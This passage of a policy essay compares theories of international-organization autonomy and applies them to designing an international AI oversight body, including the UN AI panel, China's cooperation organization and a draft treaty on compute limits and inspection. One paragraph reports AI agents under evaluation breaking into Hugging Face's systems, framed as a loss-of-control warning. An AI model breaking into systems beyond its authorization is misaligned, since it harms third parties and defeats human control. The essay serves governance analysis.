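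An organization that escapes government control can still fall under someone else's influence. A review essay, *Globalization, Development, and International Institutions* (2005), lists capture by private producers and investors as a problem separate from capture by rich countries and internal dysfunction. Lall's index counts any non-government funding as a sign of autonomy, regardless of who gives it or what they want in return. He argues that private groups usually have only indirect influence because they have no formal vote. That is less true of Gavi and the Global Fund, which include companies and charities in their governance. His main results hold when such partnerships are excluded.

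Lall also argues that organizations can be free from government control and still face scrutiny. Using data that go back to 1960, he argues that organizations with strong partnerships and hard-to-monitor tasks are more likely to set up independent evaluation offices, open their records and hear complaints from people they have harmed. These arrangements can improve performance by exposing mistakes, and they provide the feedback whose absence Barnett and Finnemore consider dangerous. Autonomous organizations may therefore do well partly because many of them have ways to find out when they are failing.

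### Organizations the data leave out

More than three quarters of the organizations in the 2017 study work on development, education, health, the environment or humanitarian aid. Neither study includes UN peacekeeping or the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vaccination programmes and development loans produce results that staff can measure within a few years. Peacekeeping missions often have vague mandates and little reliable feedback, and Barnett and Finnemore would expect independence to do the most harm under these conditions. A test would need to compare autonomous organizations that get good feedback with those that do not.

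Organizations that check whether states keep their promises, as weapons inspectors do, tended to have less actual autonomy in Lall's data, but the link was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for partnerships and other differences. Lall thinks these organizations have less autonomy because governments can easily watch their work. His index does not measure division within the Security Council, which protected the inspectors in Iraq in 2003.

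Autonomy may also do less for an organization that depends on governments for soldiers. More autonomy would not have given the UN force in Rwanda the battalions it lacked. In Bosnia, the Secretariat had real power over air strikes but was reluctant to use it.

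## What the dispute implies for an international AI body

An international body for AI would need engineers and access to data centres, not soldiers. Its staff could still fail to pass on a warning, as UN officials did over Rwanda, and its member governments could still ignore one. Some protections against the first failure make the second more likely, so anyone designing such a body has to decide how much to worry about each.

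### What exists now

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees cannot join, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest.

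The panel assesses existing research and produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. It can add briefs on particular subjects, but military AI is outside its remit. It has no right to enter a data centre or see a company's records. The UN supports it from existing resources, and governments, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions as long as these are public. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that begins in September 2027. Governments choose the members and decide whether the panel continues, but nothing in the resolution lets a government veto or edit a report.

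The panel has been outspoken so far. When it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, co-chair Yoshua Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In September the panel published a brief on an incident at a named company, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The panel warned that stopping these agents did not ensure that people could control more capable ones.

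Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, finds the July report less direct about who is responsible for harm. The report defines AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it, which he takes to be an attempt at neutrality. If he is right, the definition resembles the UN reports in which cholera "emerged" in Haiti. But he also quotes a line from the report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, and the September brief names OpenAI in its title.

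The underlying difficulty, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), is that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

China has meanwhile founded a separate organization, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement creating it on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Cao and Sun (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that by November it had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

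The agreement describes the organization as independent, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), but Lall found that formal independence is a poor guide to independence in practice. A ministry spokesman said in November that the organization would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South, which is closer to an aid agency's work than to an inspector's.

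### A draft treaty run by two governments

In September 2026, world leaders at the UN called for restraint in the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at every cognitive task. In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. They accept that there was no political will for their treaty in 2025.

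The draft limits training, the computation that produces an AI model. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

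An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A Director-General would head the secretariat, called the Coalition Technical Body.

| | UN scientific panel | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| **Who appoints** | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The Executive Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them |
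| **Who pays** | The UN, from existing resources, plus voluntary donors | Council members, on a scale they set themselves |
| **Who inspects** | Nobody | American and Chinese inspectors for monitored training runs. For suspected sites, a team that both the inspected and the requesting state accept |
| **Who publishes** | The panel | The Director-General can publish details of model tests if this may reduce the chance of human extinction |
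| **Who can block** | The Assembly can change or end the mandate | The United States or China, acting alone |

Scher and colleagues compare their council to the IAEA's governing board, but that board is much larger and none of its members has a veto. The draft requires council consensus to inspect a suspected site, even when the site is in a council member's own territory. Either government on the council could therefore block an inspection of itself.

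The draft partly makes up for this by relying very little on its secretariat. The United States and China would each do their own verification, using their intelligence agencies, and the secretariat would have to pass everything it receives to both, so no official could keep a warning from either government. The other members would have no such guarantee, though the council could choose to share sensitive information with some of them. They could end up as poorly informed as the elected members of the Security Council were in 1994.

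The same paper outlines an even simpler arrangement as a step towards the treaty. Each year, the two governments would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware and the locations of data centres. They would also notify each other of large training runs. The arrangement would have no secretariat, so it could not fail because of staff culture, but nobody independent could tell the rest of the world that a report was false.

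Others have proposed that governments develop advanced AI in one joint project. Scher and colleagues reject this as a starting point because nobody yet knows how to make such AI safe, but they suggest that a globally monitored project could be one of the conditions for ending the ban. The project's staff would judge the safety of their own work. Progress in building AI is also easier to measure than safety, so Barnett and Finnemore's theory would predict that staff gradually come to treat progress as the goal. The state-centred theory would predict quarrels over who gets the results first.

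### Remedies that conflict

The two diagnoses lead to different rules on almost every design question.

| Decision | If staff culture is the danger | If member states are the danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget** | The governing body reviews it closely and can withhold money | The agency has an income that no government can cut off |
| **Head of the agency** | A short term, with easy dismissal | One long term, with dismissal only for misconduct |
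| **Staff** | Regular rotation, so that newcomers question routines | Secure careers, so that no government can punish them |
| **Inspections** | The governing body supervises them and outsiders evaluate them | Staff can start them without permission |
| **Findings** | Outside reviewers check them, and staff who disagree can record why | The agency publishes them automatically |
| **Violations** | The governing body weighs each case | Governments agree on responses in advance, and a majority vote triggers them |

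The Director-General's term of office shows the conflict most clearly. Under the draft treaty, the council could quickly remove a Director-General who had become complacent. But one who wants a second term has to please both Washington and Beijing. A government that wanted to end an investigation could also cite poor management as its reason for dismissing the Director-General, and outsiders would find that hard to disprove.

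Rotation has a similar drawback. An inspector who joins for three years may notice what long-serving colleagues no longer see, but will soon need another job, perhaps with a government or company that the agency inspects. Secure careers reduce that pressure but give habits more time to become entrenched.

Majority voting would stop one state from blocking the agency, but the states that most need inspecting might then refuse to join. Stone's argument about outside options applies especially well here, because the United States and China can each develop advanced AI without anyone's help. A weak treaty that both accept might do more than a strong one that both reject. Majorities can also misuse inspections, for example by repeatedly sending inspectors to an unpopular country.

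Close supervision would do little to correct officials' bad habits if the governing body checked only whether they had followed the rules. It would help more if governments could not give instructions on open cases but reviewed closed ones to see whether inspectors had found what was there. An outside evaluator who reports to every member could also do these reviews. Either way, some bad decisions would go uncorrected until the case closed, which could be too late with AI.

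### Expertise as protection and as a blindfold

Lall argues that specialized work protects an organization from governments, while Barnett and Finnemore argue that shared training narrows its staff's view. Both effects could occur in an international AI agency, but the protection would be weakest against the governments that matter most. A small country may be unable to question the judgement of the agency's engineers about a training run, but the United States and China have large AI industries and intelligence services and may know more than the agency does.

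A shared outlook is a greater danger than usual for an international AI body because few people have the expertise it would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. They also cite David Luan, the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a leading model with a very large computing budget. An inspectorate would have to hire people with similar backgrounds, many of them former colleagues of the people they inspect. These inspectors would know where to look, but they might also share the companies' idea of what is normal.

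Counting arithmetic operations could become a ritual, as counting declared nuclear material did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² in three years. Inspectors who still looked only for training runs above 10²⁴ could follow their instructions perfectly and miss every model of that ability.

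The draft treaty bans research that would cause this decline, and lets the Director-General lower the limit immediately in an urgent case. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This lets the experts act quickly while leaving the final decision to the council, but either government can restore the old limit by doing nothing.

An agency could get better feedback by testing its own inspectors. A small separate team would arrange a harmless, undeclared training run at a cooperating data centre and see whether the inspectors noticed it. Staff would find it hard to explain away repeated failures, while a record of successes would make it harder for governments to dismiss a real finding. The tests would take up inspectors' time, and at least one data-centre owner would have to keep the test secret.

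### When the partners are the companies

Lall credits outside partners with shielding organizations from governments. The obvious partners for an AI agency are AI companies, which have the expertise, computing power and money, but the agency would mainly be overseeing those same companies. An agency that relied on their help might resist governments well and score highly on Lall's index of autonomy, yet still be lenient with the companies.

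The UN panel can already accept private contributions. Publishing them lets outsiders look for a connection between gifts and findings, but does not make the panel less dependent on donors. The limit of two members with the same affiliation protects the panel more directly, although people from different companies may share an interest in light regulation.

The problem is bigger if governments leave oversight to the industry. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a commitment that AI executives signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment is "morally binding", leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive the reports. Although the arrangement was American, it would affect an international inspector, because much of the evidence about a training run would be in reports that only the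 company had seen.

Compulsory fees would be safer than gifts. Governments could agree that the owner of every monitored data centre pays a fixed amount per chip, so that neither a company nor a government could punish the agency by withdrawing support. But the agency would then earn more as the number of chips grew, which would give it a reason to welcome growth it may need to restrain. Dividing a fixed total fee among the owners would avoid that incentive.

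Universities could also help by checking the agency's methods, and campaign groups could lobby governments that ignore its findings. Both have less money than the companies and usually less access, so they would offer less of the protection that Lall describes.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose an agency with many member states enforces the draft treaty's limits, and an inspector visits a declared data centre in one of its most powerful members. The site has 16,000 H100 chips. The operator says the chips only run existing models, but their power use and the traffic between them look more like training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 such chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that rate, 16,000 would pass the banned level of 10²⁴ in about 17 hours, so even a few days' delay matters.

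The inspector may never report what she saw. If her form only requires her to check that the number of chips matches the register, and it does, she can complete it honestly and leave. The culture explanation predicts this kind of failure, and a rule that inspectors must record anything they cannot explain would help. The state-centred explanation predicts trouble before the visit, because the draft lets the inspected state reject members of the team that visits a suspected site, so it could hold out for people it expects to be lenient. Drawing names at random from a list that all member states had already accepted would make this harder.

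Her report then goes to the department that analyses data centres. Its engineers have seen odd power readings before, and most turned out to be faults or maintenance, so they want to ask the operator informally before telling anyone senior. Each delay is reasonable, but after enough of them the department may stop treating these readings as warnings, a process known as the normalization of deviance. A deadline for passing the report on would help, as would a second team with no working relationship with the operator. A government could also slow the report through officials it has loaned to the body, which is a reason to keep those officials off cases involving their own country.

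The head of the agency has more to lose. An accusation might cost inspectors their access to every other site in the country, and the evidence is still incomplete. UN officials in Sri Lanka similarly weighed speaking out against keeping access. Silence at this point could come from a bureaucratic culture that assumes discretion always protects the mission, or from the accused government's say in the head's reappointment. Limiting the head to a single term removes the second motive but not the first. A legal duty to notify members within 48 hours works against both, because the head no longer has a choice.

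The state-centred explanation most strongly predicts that action will stop at the governing body. The accused state or an ally can say that the evidence is weak and ask for more time. If the body needs consensus, that objection is enough to block action. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for inspections in Scher and colleagues' draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft drops this protection. Adopting it would help, but governments must also be willing to request inspections, and none requested one of this kind in the convention's first 25 years.

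Finally, governments may fail to respond even after inspectors confirm the run. Sanctions would hurt the countries that impose them, and nobody is likely to attack a great power over a data centre. Bureaucratic culture has little to do with this failure. Responses that governments have agreed on in advance would help if they are small enough to be credible. Under the draft, the secretariat must approve every transfer of AI chips, so the treaty could automatically suspend approvals for the country until inspectors have full access. This would affect a state with its own chip factories less.

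The draft also lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. The member should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, but it does not need the council's permission, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. This gets around a veto, but it could also let a powerful state attack on the basis of its own intelligence when inspectors had found nothing, much as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

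A hypothetical example shows why it matters where warnings usually stop. Suppose the inspector, the department and the head each pass on a true warning 80 percent of the time, and governments act on 10 percent of the warnings they receive.

| | Each staff member or office passes it on | Governments act | Chance of a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting point** | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| **Perfect staff** | 100% | 10% | 10% |
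| **More willing governments** | 80% | 50% | 26% |
| **Both** | 100% | 50% | 50% |

With these numbers, changing what governments do raises the chance of a response more than perfecting the staff does. The opposite would be true if governments acted on 90 percent of the warnings they received but only 40 percent of warnings got through each of the three staff steps. The chance of a response would then be about 6 percent. Perfect governments would barely change it, while perfect staff would raise it to 90 percent. A designer who does not know which case is more realistic has a reason to prefer measures that work in both.

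### Telling every member at once

The best candidate for a safeguard against failures by both staff and member states is sending inspectors' findings to all members at the same time. Staff could not withhold a finding once it was in the system, and powerful governments could not hide it from other members or claim they had never heard it. Sharing findings might also change some votes, as better information did among elected members of the Security Council over Rwanda, although published casualty figures did not persuade the Council to act over Sri Lanka.

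The main drawback of sending every alarm to every government is false alarms. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks a year, and two of the sites are hiding a banned training run. If their method catches 90 percent of real violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent sites, about 20 of the roughly 22 alarms would be false. Members would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and the agency would have accused many innocent operators.

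A second, independent check with the same accuracy would leave about two alarms a year, roughly 80 percent of them real. It would also take time and lower the share of violations that inspectors catch from 90 to 81 percent. The second check would help less if both teams made the same mistakes, such as misreading the same type of chip. A sensible rule might allow 48 hours for the second check and then release the result whether or not the staff felt ready. With 16,000 chips, the run in the scenario would be well past the limit by then, so inspectors would need separate authority to have the chips paused while they checked.

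Sending every member a full report could also reveal trade secrets, military work or the inspectors' methods, and knowing those methods would help the next violator. Intelligence agencies often share information on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, so some would tell the international body less if every member received everything. All members could instead receive a short notice with the location, the suspected violation and the inspectors' degree of confidence, while fewer people saw the evidence. The accused state could then more easily call the notice unfounded.

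Protecting whistleblowers also helps under both diagnoses. The draft treaty bans retaliation, voids any contract term that would stop a person from reporting a violation, and directs members to offer asylum. These rules mainly cover violations by companies and governments. An agency worried about its own culture would also explicitly protect staff who think their superiors are suppressing a finding. But false or malicious reports would take time to check, and a government might see asylum for its engineers as an invitation to betray it.

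An easier measure is to record requests and refusals. If the agency needs 300 inspectors but expects money for only 100, its head would have to publicly ask for all 300, and governments would have to reply. This would prevent officials from assuming a refusal without asking and governments from saying that nobody had asked. The request should let the agency keep the 100 if governments refuse the rest. Otherwise, the agency could end up with fewer inspectors than if it had asked for only 100.

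### How far the older cases apply

Weapons inspection is the earlier case closest to an AI agency, but the differences are large. Iraq had just lost a war and had to let inspectors go anywhere, and nobody can impose such terms on the United States or China. The permanent five did not have to worry that a peacekeeping mission would be sent to their own cities, but an AI agency would most need to inspect its most powerful members. This makes the state-centred explanation more relevant to AI than it was to Rwanda.

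Lall's results are a weaker guide to an AI inspectorate, because most of the organizations he studied provide something their members want, such as loans or vaccines, while an inspectorate mostly raises suspicions about its members. Governments may tolerate an independent vaccine programme for years because they like the results, but turn against an independent inspectorate as soon as it starts inspecting. His findings are more useful for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, if it does concentrate on helping poorer countries.

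The peacekeeping cases apply best to decisions made inside a headquarters. Officials in New York could decide what to tell the Security Council without commanding an army, and the head of an AI agency would face similar choices about incomplete evidence and angry governments. The cases are a much weaker guide to dealing with companies, because AI companies own the systems an agency would oversee and employ most of the people who understand them, while no private firm had a comparable position where peacekeepers patrolled.

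Scher and colleagues point out that arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is another precedent for the draft treaty. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections of each other's nuclear forces in the first few years. They had no large international secretariat, so there was little staff culture to blame if something went wrong. But inspection can only supply evidence of a violation, not make a powerful government stop. The United States left another of these treaties, on intermediate-range missiles, in 2019 because it said Russia was cheating.
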